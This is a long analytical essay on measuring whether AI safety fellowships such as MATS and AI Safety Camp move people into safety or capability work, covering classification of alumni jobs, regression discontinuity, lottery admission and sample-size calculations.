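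The 4.5% is the closest thing to a count of capability workers across several programmes, but it would include a lab's lawyers, the engineers who protect its models from theft, and any safety researcher whose profile gives only the company's name. It also leaves out anyone who builds more powerful AI at a start-up or a chip company. Nobody can say whether the figure is too high or too low overall without going back to the 30 profiles, which Clay offered to do.

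The bigger problem is that the dataset covers only between a third and a half of all alumni, by Clay's estimate. It has profiles for 218 MATS fellows, or 49% of the 446 that MATS was advertising, which is barely higher than the 46% response rate to MATS's survey in 2024. Looking people up avoids non-response only if the search starts from a complete list of names.

The people missing from LinkedIn may differ from those who ignore surveys. The reader who spotted the gap suggested that some had left AI for fields where the name MATS means little to employers, and that others were senior enough in AI safety to have removed it to avoid unwanted messages. The reader thought the first group was probably larger. If 80% of the 218 work in safety but only half of the other 228 do, the share for all 446 is 65%. Capability workers could be under- or over-represented, since an engineer on a pretraining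 team might drop an old safety fellowship from their profile or keep it because it impresses recruiters.

Clay's most reliable results are about movement between fellowships, because people list fellowships by name. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 had done one afterwards. At ERA, a research fellowship, 20.2% went on to another programme, compared with 6.9% at MATS. Clay thought this movement looked inefficient. One reader compared it to students doing several internships before graduating, and another pointed out that some people need six months of support instead of three.

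Both replies are reasonable, but the overlap affects how we should interpret the programmes' success rates. Somebody who goes from ERA to MATS counts as still in AI safety even without a job offer. If they later get a job, both programmes can count it as a success. Kidd has acknowledged that dividing the credit is hard, and recommends judging each programme by how well it handles its own stage of the route into the field.

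### What AI Safety Camp's participants published

Holton and Yagudin, who assessed AI Safety Camp for Arb Research, had the advantage of starting from the participants. They chose 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which had taken place online and long enough ago for careers to have changed. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, excluding the camp project and anything that grew out of it.

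To be more cautious, they set aside 13 of the 21 because these people already had research experience in AI or a related field and might have moved into safety anyway. They judged that the other 8 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. A typical example was Fabien Roger, now at Redwood Research.

Setting aside everyone with a background in AI is a sensible way to count newcomers, but it could miss the people who matter most to the dispute about capabilities. A machine-learning researcher who turns to safety after attending a camp might otherwise have trained larger models. The camp may therefore have drawn more people away from capability work than the figure of 8 suggests. It also may not have, because experienced researchers who sign up for a safety camp have often already decided to work on safety.

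The method could not have identified participants who became capability researchers. Holton and Yagudin stated at the outset that they assumed the camp had no negative effects on its participants or the field. Their first search also did not distinguish papers on AI safety from other AI papers, so the 21 could have included a participant who began publishing on how to train models more cheaply. Publications are also a poor way to find people at frontier labs, which have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret. Someone on a pretraining team may publish nothing for years, and this search could not distinguish them from someone who had gone into banking.

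They estimated from the 8 in 101, after allowing for weaknesses in their data, that the camp turns 5% to 10% of participants into safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and they had 70% confidence in that range. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

They compared this with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays people an average of about $53,000 a year to learn the skills for safety work. The camp looks cheap by comparison across most of the range. But if its true rate were 1.6%, the most pessimistic reading of their survey, each researcher would cost between about $38,000 and $188,000. None of these figures includes the new researcher's subsequent salary.

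Holton had expected to find almost no one whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many clear examples there were. The assessment cost the organisers $10,000, which programmes with budgets in the millions could easily afford.

### Eight to one

MATS has since given a less flattering ratio than its survey did. In a 2026 forum comment, someone who referred to "our alumni" wrote that alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capability roles eight to one in MATS's longitudinal career data, which follow the same people over time. The commenter is probably Kidd, because the comment appears to revise an estimate from the 2023 reply to critics that he wrote for MATS. MATS had earlier told a reader that it was searching for every alumnus, and the data presumably come from that search.

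The comment gives no date for the data, no number of people and no definition of either kind of role. If the ratio covers the same alumni as the 80% in safety or security that MATS advertises, about 10% of them do capability work. That could be consistent with Clay's 4.5%, because 10% of the 218 MATS profiles is about 22 people, who could all be among Clay's 30 if few of the governance fellows took capability jobs.

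It is a long way from the 2024 survey, in which 56 respondents did alignment work and one worked on capabilities. Several things could explain the difference:

- People in capability jobs may have been less willing to answer the survey, in which case the search found alumni whom the survey had missed.
- The survey took place in 2024, and some alumni have probably moved into capability work since then.
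- The survey covered people who had finished by summer 2023. The newer ratio may include several hundred later fellows, whom MATS recruited more widely.
- The 56 included 21 independent researchers, and without them the survey ratio falls to 35 to one. Whoever compiled the newer data may have classified such people differently.
- Respondents classified their own jobs. An outsider who saw only the name of a frontier lab might have put some of the same jobs under capabilities.
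- One capability worker is a tiny number to base a ratio on. Adding the two who replied late would bring it down to about 19 to one.

These explanations could all be true at once, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. MATS could find out by checking where the original 72 respondents work now. If their ratio has fallen to ten to one, job changes since the survey explain most of the difference. If it is still about 56 to one, the difference must come from people who did not answer, later cohorts or a change in definitions.

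The commenter also argues that the field would gain even at a much lower ratio, but whether it would depends on how much good or harm each person does. Comparing the two groups first requires agreement on who belongs in each.

### Whether a safety job at a lab counts as safety work

MATS generally counts alumni on frontier labs' safety teams as successes, but Ellen would count most of them as losses. Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot invent ways to contain AI systems as fast as their colleagues make those systems more complex and connect them to the outside world. Their work also helps the company sell its models, and research into what a model might do can give others at the lab ideas for building it. Tests for dangerous abilities carry a similar risk, because a team that can measure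 an ability can also train a model to improve at it.

He adds that managers can move staff to work they did not choose, and those who refuse may lose their jobs. He also thinks a visible safety team helps a lab lobby politicians and recruit idealistic people for its capability teams. If he is right about recruitment, no record of alumni careers could measure the damage, because the people recruited this way would never have attended a programme.

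The people who answered Ellen mostly based their arguments on who would be hired instead. One wrote that if a safety-minded researcher turns down the job, the lab will hire someone less skilled and less motivated by safety, and the company will gradually care less about the risks. The same commenter also defended capability jobs, arguing that someone else would do the engineering about as well. An engineer who worries about AI, the commenter added, would see more of what the company is building, and colleagues would find that engineer's warnings harder to dismiss than those of someone whose job is safety.

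This is a better argument for safety jobs than for capability jobs. It assumes that the lab would otherwise have hired someone about as good, but labs compete fiercely for the best engineers, and hiring one more may mean that more work gets done. It also assumes that people keep their beliefs, since an engineer who loses their concern for safety is no better for safety than whoever the lab would otherwise have hired. In its 2023 advice on lab jobs, 80,000 Hours passed on a warning from experts that people can come to think safety matters less because everyone around them thinks so, without hearing an argument they would now accept.

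Ellen argued instead that taking a lab job should not be treated as one person's decision. If careers organisations stopped recommending these jobs and explained why, a whole community might start to oppose what the labs are doing. He would rather see less talented people take the jobs. Tallinn conceded something similar about his investments in the labs. People who agree about what one researcher contributes at Anthropic could therefore still disagree about whether MATS should send fifty researchers there.

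Some evidence suggests that insiders can be useful. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for OpenAI staff, reports that current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained meaningful clarifications and commitments. It also names two former employees for what they did after leaving: Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Their careers are better evidence that experience at a lab can be valuable later than that people can change a lab from within.

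80,000 Hours disagrees with Ellen, but it has become more cautious. It told him that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. In August 2024, it explained that it had revised its June 2023 article because events over the following year had made it more concerned about the companies. Its recommendation is still "it's complicated". It thinks that a role at a frontier lab is the most useful option for some people and that some of these roles might be extremely harmful, so anyone who takes one should be willing to leave.

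In the 2023 version, 80,000 Hours was more specific about which jobs to avoid. It advised against work that makes training very large models more efficient, unless the person felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good, and it was also wary of marketing and fundraising jobs. It thought many junior capability jobs would do no harm. It had asked the 22 people it considered best informed whether someone worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities, and the 11 who replied gave a range of answers. A researcher coding LinkedIn profiles is therefore unlikely to be able to tell from a job title whether a capability job is harmful.

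Kidd doubts that anyone can completely separate safety research from capabilities research. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, he said that "all safety work is capabilities work". The only exception he could imagine was a sealed lab with enormous resources and perfectly loyal staff who revealed nothing until the end. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, though he was evenly split on whether it had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought that someone else would soon have invented it, and that safety researchers needed the more capable models that followed for some of their experiments.

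The head of a programme that reports an eight to one ratio cannot decide which side of it the best-known piece of safety research belongs on. The ratio is still meaningful, because a pretraining engineer and someone who tests models for deception have different aims and effects, even if each sometimes helps the other. But a large group falls between them, and the ratio depends heavily on how that group is classified.

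Kidd also distinguished between kinds of safety research by how much they need the latest models, which could help with part of this group. A lot of excellent interpretability research uses models well behind the frontier, which anyone can download. Research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one needs the latest systems more. A critic could reasonably ask why an interpretability researcher has to work at a lab, while granting that supervision researchers have a stronger case for access.

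### One cohort under three rules

The invented cohort from the start also has a ratio of eight to one, with 64 alumni in safety work, 8 in capability work and 28 in something else. Those counts come from classifying people by team. The table divides the same 100 people into more detailed jobs and classifies them in two other ways.

| Job | People | By employer | By team | By likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
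| Safety research outside the labs, with little commercial use | 34 | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Safety research outside the labs that companies use to improve products | 6 | Safety | Safety | Capability |
| Lab safety team, testing models for dangerous behaviour | 10 | Capability | Safety | Safety |
| Lab safety team, training models to follow instructions | 14 | Capability | Safety | Capability |
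| Lab security, protecting models from theft | 2 | Capability | Something else | Safety |
| Lab team that trains larger models | 5 | Capability | Capability | Capability |
| Start-up that builds more capable AI agents | 3 | Capability | Capability | Capability |
| Unrelated work or study | 26 | Something else | Something else | Something else |
| **Safety to capability** | | **40 to 34** | **64 to 8** | **46 to 28** |

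For the same people in the same jobs, the ratio of safety to capability researchers is 1.2 to one when they are classified by employer, 8 to one by team and 1.6 to one by likely effect. Clay's measure, which counts people at frontier labs outside safety teams, would give 7%. That is close to the 8% who do capability work when classified by team, but the people counted are partly different, because Clay's measure would include the two security staff and miss the three people at the start-up.

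Classifying people by employer is easiest, because a LinkedIn profile nearly always lists one, but it is also the crudest method, since it doesn't account for what people do there. Team is usually a better guide to a person's work, but it takes more effort to find out, and companies choose their own team names. If a lab renamed its instruction-following group "alignment", programmes with alumni in that group would show a higher ratio of safety to capability researchers, even though the alumni's work hadn't changed.

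Likely effect is what people care about, but it is the hardest to judge. Someone who agreed with Ellen would count all 31 people at the labs under capability, which gives the same 40 to 34 as the employer rule. Someone who believed that worried engineers make labs safer would count all 31 under safety, even the five who train larger models, which gives 71 to 3. A single ratio published under this rule would mostly reflect the programme's opinion of the labs.

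Publishing employer and team separately would be more useful, because readers could then judge the effects themselves. This would require only two extra columns in a spreadsheet. MATS might have to combine some categories for small cohorts to protect privacy, but with several hundred alumni it could report how many work on lab safety teams without identifying anyone.

### Moves between safety and capability teams

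Even a perfect classification would describe people's careers on only one date. Clay says the dataset could show what share of alumni are still in AI safety after one, two and three years. Nobody appears to have published that analysis, or any count of people who have moved between safety and capability teams.

Most of the known cases are famous ones. Jan Leike, whom The Cognitive Revolution mentions, led a safety team at OpenAI and now co-leads one at Anthropic, so he would count as a safety worker throughout. Leung and Kokotajlo left the labs. People who leave a lab over safety often explain why publicly, while someone who transfers from a safety team to a product team has no reason to announce it. The famous cases therefore give almost no idea of which move is more common.

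Some changes in what researchers work on would not appear in any public record. Ellen passed on a rumour that managers at Google were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing the company's Gemini model for release. He heard it third-hand and could not confirm it, so it is very weak evidence that this happened. But such a change is plausible, and the researchers' titles, teams and LinkedIn profiles would stay the same.

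MATS has information that could help predict who switches. In the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors rated how strongly each scholar was motivated to reduce the risks of AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 15% of scholars scored 5 or lower. A 5 described somebody who was partly motivated by the risks but might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. These ratings were impressions formed over a few months, but MATS could now check whether the scholars with low scores are more likely to be in capability jobs.

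Switching could change the ratio quite quickly even if people were no more likely to leave safety than to join it. The table lists 24 people on lab safety teams and 5 who train larger models. If 5% of each group moved to the other every year, more people would leave safety than enter it, because far more started there. After five years, about 20 would be on safety teams and 9 would be training larger models, and the ratio for the whole cohort would have fallen from eight to one to about five to one. The 5% rate is invented, and the real one could be much lower or could favour safety.

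LinkedIn alone is unlikely to show the real rate, since many people never update their profile when they change teams within a company. Some labs publish contributor lists with new models and group staff by the work they did, which would supply some of the missing information. Programmes could do better by emailing their alumni at labs once a year to ask which team they are on. Some would not reply, but the programme would know who they were and could ask a former mentor or colleague.

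## Comparing admitted and rejected applicants

Even a complete, up-to-date record of alumni jobs can't show where the same people would have worked without the programme. Selective programmes can estimate this better than most organisations because they score applicants and keep the scores. If the threshold for admission is 70, an applicant who scored 69 is probably very similar to one who scored 71, except that only the second was admitted. The rejected applicant's job is therefore a reasonable guess at the job the admitted applicant would have had without the programme.

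Thomas-Walters found no published comparison of this kind in a 2026 audit, and proposed a way to make one from existing records. A programme would take its stored application scores, find out what people on both sides of the admission threshold were doing 18 months after the decision, and check whether the share in full-time AI safety work jumps at the threshold. Publications would be a second outcome. Most of this information is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so the programme wouldn't need to run a survey.

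Her proposal works best if small differences in score mean very little, and some evidence suggests this is true. A senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers and rated the same people again. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by a point or more on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". An assessor who makes errors that large is unlikely to be able to distinguish an applicant who scores 69 from one who scores 71.

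### Estimating the jump

The design that Thomas-Walters recommends is regression discontinuity, which Cattaneo and Titiunik (2022) trace back to Thistlethwaite and Campbell. It compares people just above and just below a score that decides who gets something. In its simplest form, the analyst fits one equation to the data:

Y = a + b·D + c·(X − T) + e

X is an applicant's score and T is the admission threshold. D is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for rejected ones. Y is 1 for applicants who later do safety work and 0 for the rest. The number a is the chance of safety work for a rejected applicant right at the threshold, c is how much that chance rises with each point of score, and e covers everything else about the person. The number b is the jump in the chance of safety work at the threshold, which estimates the programme's effect.

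Suppose the threshold is 70, a is 45%, b is 12 percentage points and c is one percentage point. If rejected applicants score 55 on average and admitted applicants score 78, then 30% of the rejected and 65% of the admitted end up in safety work. The programme could truthfully report a gap of 35 percentage points, but 23 of those come from selection and only 12 from the programme's effect on the people it admitted.

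The equation assumes that the chance of safety work rises in a straight line, which it may not. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, give a more general definition that needs no straight line:

effect at T = lim(x↓T) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑T) E[Y | X = x]

E[Y | X = x] is the average outcome for people who scored x. The first term is the value this average approaches as scores fall towards the threshold, and the second is the value it approaches as scores rise towards the threshold. The difference equals the programme's effect if, without the programme, outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score.

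That condition fails if people manipulate scores around the threshold. A staff member who knows that 70 is enough might raise a friend's 68 to 71, and people with friends on the staff may be more likely to go into safety work anyway. The condition also fails if something else changes at 70, such as when the programme sends everyone who just missed out to another course. The online guide *Regression Discontinuity* recommends checking whether an unusual number of people scored just above the threshold, and whether characteristics people had before applying also change abruptly there. If people just above 70 already had more publications than those just below, the comparison is suspect.

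Economists have tested regression discontinuity against randomised trials, which assign people by chance. Marginal Revolution's *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018) describes a paper that compared estimates from the two methods at the same threshold in 15 studies and found that regression discontinuity did very well. But all of these estimates were for people near the threshold. An applicant who scored 95 might gain much more or much less.

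### A separate outcome for capability work

On Thomas-Walters's main outcome, a rejected applicant who trains larger models would score the same as one who becomes a dentist, since neither does safety work. To learn whether programmes produce capability researchers, the analyst also needs to estimate the jump in a second Y, which is 1 for people in capability work and 0 for everyone else. The two jumps could go in the same direction or in opposite directions. A programme that mostly admits physicists might increase both kinds of work, while one that mostly admits machine-learning engineers might increase safety work and reduce capability work.

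The person classifying the jobs should not know which applicants were admitted. Job titles at the labs are often ambiguous, and someone who likes the programme may count its alumni's unclear jobs as safety research. Many alumni list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so one person would have to collect the profiles and delete every mention of it before someone else classified them. The classification should again record employer and team separately.

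The search for what applicants did later has to be equally thorough for both groups. A programme usually knows where its alumni are because it stays in touch with them, but it may have had no contact with rejected applicants since rejecting them. If it used its own knowledge of alumni but only LinkedIn for rejected applicants, more of the rejected applicants would wrongly appear to be doing nothing relevant.

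Eighteen months is also a little early for MATS, because it will still be funding some fellows through its extensions and residency when the analyst looks them up. These fellows are doing safety research, but that doesn't yet show that anyone else will employ them. The analyst could count them separately and look everyone up again after three and five years, when more people will have had a chance to move into capability work.

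A programme could also run the study privately and publish it only if the result were flattering. To prevent this, it could publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data.

### Early-career grants and a start-up accelerator

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this design to study grants similar to a fellowship. The Dutch national research funder ranks recent PhDs who apply by review score and gives €250,000 grants only to those above a fixed line. The study compared the two applicants just above each line with the two just below it.

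| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in funding than applicants who had just missed the cutoff, not counting the first grant. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants did no better than those just below them, which suggests that the grant caused the gap. But the narrow winners did not publish more or get cited more than those who had just missed. The grant seems to have advanced their careers without measurably improving their research, so a programme that tracked only publications could miss an effect on careers.

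The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America, 26% of people who won an early grant later won another from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who were turned down. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from which applicants the funders chose, and the same could be true of a fellowship with an 80% or 90% placement rate.

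Most of the Dutch runners-up had stayed in academia and in the country, but many had stopped competing for grants. The design compares admission with rejection, which is slightly different from comparing a world with the programme to a world without it. Suppose an applicant narrowly misses a fellowship, concludes that she isn't good enough for safety research and takes a job training models. She would count as evidence that the fellowship keeps people out of capability work, even though she took the job because of a rejection that wouldn't have happened if the fellowship had never existed.

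*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) studies Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives young companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. Of the 3,258 applicants in the data, 616 took part. Three to five outside judges scored each application, and the top 100 or so in each round usually got in. Some applicants turned down their offers, and officials sometimes preferred a lower-ranked early-stage company, so ranking just above the cutoff raised the chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

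Statisticians call this a fuzzy design. The analyst divides the jump in the outcome at the line by the jump in the chance of taking part. If companies just above the line were 50 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below it, and 5 points more likely to raise money later, the estimated effect of taking part would be 10 points. This estimate applies to companies whose place depended on the line.

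Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found that participants were 5.6% more likely than other applicants to raise money afterwards, after adjusting for differences such as the founder's age and earlier fundraising. When they compared applicants just above and just below the admission threshold, they found no reliable effect on fundraising, staff numbers or survival. Either the money and office space did little for companies near the threshold, or the programme had mainly picked companies that were going to do well anyway.

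Start-Up Chile also ran a small entrepreneurship school, which offered monthly meetings with advisers, introductions and publicity. Companies already in the programme competed for a place by pitching to judges. The school admitted 8% of companies that scored 3.1 to 3.5 and 54% of those that scored 3.6 to 4.0. For companies near the cutoff between those ranges, the school raised the chance of securing more funding by 21% and roughly doubled the number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. This is encouraging for a fellowship built around mentors, because advice and contacts apparently helped companies when money and desk space had not.

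The evidence on the school is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Only 276 companies competed, and 59 got in. The fundraising result is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and removing a single company weakens it further. Companies above the cutoff were also more likely to have already raised money from family and friends, though adjusting for this made little difference. A study of a fellowship with 60 places would probably have similar problems.

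The Chilean study also shows why public records are a better source for outcomes than surveys. A survey of all applicants had a 9% response rate, while a later survey of participants alone had 72%. Using these answers would have meant comparing most of the participants with a small and probably unusual minority of the other applicants, so the researchers also searched the web by hand for every applicant.

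### Admission by lottery

A programme that hasn't yet chosen its next cohort could get an even better comparison by drawing lots. It would admit the applicants it is sure about, reject those who clearly aren't ready, and choose at random among the rest. Those who won and lost the draw would differ only by chance, so an analyst could compare the two groups directly, without fitting a line or deciding who was close to a threshold.

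With 120 places, MATS could admit the top 60 applicants outright and fill the other 60 places by lottery from the next 120 on its list. None of the top 60 would lose a place to bad luck. The lottery would measure the effect only on the middle group, though that group could be much larger than the few applicants next to an admissions threshold.

If assessors can't tell two applicants apart, choosing between them already involves a good deal of luck, and a lottery at least makes this explicit. Some people still find it unfair to turn away a good applicant at random, particularly at a critical point in a career. The programme should announce the rules before people apply. One suggestion is to give applicants who lose the draw a certificate saying they qualified, so that losing doesn't hurt their prospects. But employers might treat the certificate as almost as good as the fellowship, and the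 study would then underestimate the value of the fellowship's name on a résumé.

Two programmes could randomly assign applicants who would be happy with either. This would show which programme sends more people into safety or capability work, but not how either compares with attending neither.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at the 5% level. In other words, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference it was built to find, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For a lottery with two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

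n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group with the outcome, and 7.85 comes from the two standards. If 40% of losers and 60% of winners do safety work, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.24, or 0.48. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.04 gives 94.2, so the study needs about 95 people per group.

Detecting changes in rare outcomes takes far more people. A rise from 5% to 10% in the share of people doing capability work takes about 430 people per group to detect, and a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140. In the invented cohort, 8 of 100 alumni do capability work. If 14 would have done so without the programme, as in case A, a lottery would need about 420 people per group to detect the fall. If only 2 would have, as in case B, it would need about 200 per group to detect the rise.

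If MATS filled all 120 places by lottery from 240 applicants, a single cohort could therefore be enough to measure a large effect on safety work. Detecting a change from 5% to 10% in capability work would take four such cohorts. If MATS filled only half its places by lottery, it would need two cohorts for safety work and at least seven for capability work.

A smaller study could still be useful if people read it correctly. Suppose that 9 of 120 winners and 6 of 120 losers go into capability work. The difference is 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3.6 to +8.6. A rise of five points would fit these data, so they wouldn't show that the programme has no effect on capability work. But a rise of ten points would not fit, and a critic who had expected one would have to reconsider.

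Regression discontinuity needs more people than a lottery because everyone admitted has a high score, and the analyst has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of being a stronger applicant. The World Bank's *Power Calculations for Regression Discontinuity Evaluations* gives the required sample size as 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) times that of a lottery, where ρ is the correlation between score and admission (zero in a lottery). The multiplier is 4 if scores are spread evenly around the threshold, where ρ is about 0.87, and 2.75 if they form a bell curve around it.

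Those figures assume that the straight-line equation is right and that everyone's data are usable. Schochet (2009), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, likewise concluded that such studies typically need three to four times as many people as an experiment. Analysts who don't trust the straight line discard applicants far from the threshold, so they need a larger sample to begin with. Using data from four education studies, Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, estimated that this approach needs 9 to 17 times as many people as an experiment.

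| Difference to detect | Lottery, people per group | Discontinuity, 4 times | Discontinuity, 9 times | Discontinuity, 17 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work, 40% against 60% | 95 | 380 | 855 | 1,615 |
| Capability work, 5% against 10% | 430 | 1,720 | 3,870 | 7,310 |
| Capability work, 2% against 4% | 1,140 | 4,560 | 10,260 | 19,380 |

A fuzzy threshold increases the required sample size further. If crossing the threshold raises the chance of a place by 60 percentage points instead of 100, the study needs almost three times as many people. In the World Bank's worked example, a fuzzy discontinuity study needs 6,568 people where a trial needs 264.

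MATS has had 446 fellows so far, which is just about enough to measure a large effect on safety work under the most favourable assumptions, but not enough to measure a plausible effect on capability work. LASR Labs, which is much smaller, could measure neither. This is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. Detecting a change from 5% to 10% in capability work would take most of those fellows if the multiplier is 4, and nearly two years' worth of fellows if it is 9. A change from 2% to 4% would be hard to detect even with data from the whole field.

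Programmes score applicants differently, so the pooled analysis would have to use each person's distance from their own programme's threshold. It would also have to count each person only once, even if they applied to several programmes. The result would be an average, which could hide opposite effects if engineering bootcamps push people towards capability work and policy fellowships push them away from it. Pooling only similar programmes would be safer but would leave fewer people to study. Free software, such as *Power, Sample Size, and Minimum Detectable Effect Calculations for RD Designs* (2026), can calculate what effects a given set of scores could detect before anyone looks up applicants' careers.

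If the numbers are too small even after pooling, Thomas-Walters would settle for comparing admitted applicants with near-misses directly. This would probably overstate a programme's effect on safety work, because the admitted applicants were somewhat stronger to begin with, but it would still be far more informative than a placement rate without a comparison group.

### Objections to controlled comparisons

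Kidd's strongest objection to a lottery at MATS is that mentors, rather than staff, choose the fellows. The mentors are unpaid volunteers who want to work only with the best people. He considers them MATS's main clients and thinks strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, so losing a few of them because of a lottery would hurt the program. But a study of past cohorts would require nothing from mentors. A lottery wouldn't have to overrule them either, since a mentor with one place left could name two people he'd be equally glad to take, and one could be picked at random.

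Mentors' choices make past cohorts harder to study. MATS used its own score to decide who advanced, but most of those who advanced still didn't get a place. If only 15% of the people just above the cutoff got a place, the study would need about 44 times as many people as it would with a clean threshold. The mentors' own rankings would work better. Wherever a mentor's places ran out, the study could compare the last person to get an offer with the first not to get one, much like the Dutch applicants on either side of the line. But if a mentor ranked only two people for two places, there is no near-miss to study.

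Kidd also objects that there may be only a few years before human-level AI, that every cohort counts, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. This is a serious argument against a lottery, because a draw for the January 2027 cohort would produce its first 18-month results in mid-2028. But it is a weak argument against Thomas-Walters's proposal, because everyone who applied in 2024 or earlier has already passed the 18-month mark. Looking up 380 admitted and 380 rejected applicants at ten minutes each would take about 127 hours, or three weeks of one person's time.

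If MATS mainly aims to bring people into the field sooner, the same data could test whether it does. The analyst would record how many months each applicant took to find a first safety job, then compare applicants on either side of the admission threshold. Alumni have the impression that MATS saved them time, and MATS could check this against how long similar people took without it.

A reader who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, argued that a bootcamp may admit 15 people but exist mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A study of the threshold would compare the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it wouldn't measure the bootcamp's effect on those three. Another reader asked whether a few people might account for much of a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find their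 own way into the field, so the programme may make less difference to them than to people near the threshold. She accepted that her design is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

Both positions are plausible, but neither side has data on how much the top applicants gain. An outstanding physicist might have reached a safety team anyway, or might never have considered it without a mentor. The ML4Good rater did not think anyone admitted from the bottom tenth had ever finished in the top tenth. This is hard to reconcile with the senior researcher's ratings, in which one of the two strongest people had begun below average. If organisers can't identify the best three in advance, some of those three will be near the admission threshold, and a large enough study would include them.

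The rater also pointed out that some thresholds are not arbitrary. A programme may admit everyone who meets a certain standard, running a camp for 15 if 15 out of 100 applicants meet it and for 25 if 25 do. Regression discontinuity can handle this, because it requires a threshold but not a shortage of places. The 3.6 at Start-Up Chile's school was an informal standard of this kind. Neither the judges nor the companies knew about it, which helped because people who know the pass mark are tempted to push borderline cases over it. An absolute standard rules out a lottery unless more people pass than the programme can take.

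Many rejected applicants keep applying, and a near-miss at one fellowship may well get into another. Suppose that a fellowship raises the share in safety work by 20 percentage points compared with no fellowship at all, but that 30% of near-misses join one that is just as good. The jump at the admission threshold would be 14 points. That number is more useful to a donor deciding whether to fund this fellowship when the others already exist, but it would understate the combined effect of all the fellowships. Dropping the 30% from the analysis would bias the comparison, because the remaining near-misses would be less determined. The analyst should keep them in and report how many found another programme.

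Finally, applicants gave their details to get a place, and studying their careers is a different purpose. Thomas-Walters thinks a programme should either ask past applicants for permission or document why its legitimate interest in the research justifies using their data. In both cases it should replace names with codes before the analysis and report nothing about individuals. Asking permission is more courteous, but it would bring back the problem with surveys, since a rejected applicant who now trains models has little reason to say yes. For future rounds, a programme could include a consent box on the application form, so that people decide before they know whether they will get in or where they will end up working. Kairos is building a shared database of applicants and participants who agree to be included. It could hold most of the data a pooled study needs if enough rejected applicants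 agree to stay in it.

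## How open groups and events could be tested

A club that admits everyone has no narrowly rejected applicants to compare its members with, so a researcher needs a different comparison group. The closest attempt so far is Fodor and Tidmarsh's *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* (2024), which compared people who attended an effective altruism conference in Melbourne in September 2023 with people who did not. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who had helped to organise the conference, found almost no evidence that it had changed attendees.

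### Six months after a conference

In the weeks before the conference, Fodor and Tidmarsh sent a questionnaire to the roughly 300 people who had a place. They recruited a comparison group through the Australian movement's mailing list, its Facebook groups and personal invitations, and asked both groups the same questions again about six months later. Then they checked whether attendees' answers had changed more than the comparison group's, a method called difference-in-differences. The questions covered events attended, friends in the movement, donations, views on causes such as AI risk, and how recently people had, for example, read the movement's forum or applied for a job at one of its organisations.

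The groups were quite different from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the comparison group, and knew 12.9 people in the movement well enough to ask a favour, compared with 4.9. They had also donated less (A$839 compared with A$2,430), probably because more of them were students. The method still works despite these gaps, because it requires only that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

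Of the 20 numerical measures, 19 showed no significant effect, mostly because neither group changed much. The exception was donations. Attendees' average rose by A$43, while the comparison group's fell by A$1,263, or about half, for an apparent effect of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh's explanation was that people who give once a year, just before the Australian tax year ends in June, would have reported a large donation in the first survey and none in the second. When they excluded likely annual donors, the estimated effect fell to A$341 and was no longer significant.

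The null results are weak evidence too. Of the 65 attendees who answered the first survey, 38 answered the second, about 14% of everyone at the conference. The comparison group shrank from 69 to 40. One reader calculated that a study this size had only a 23% chance of detecting differences as small as those apparent in the data, and that it would have needed about 200 people per group.

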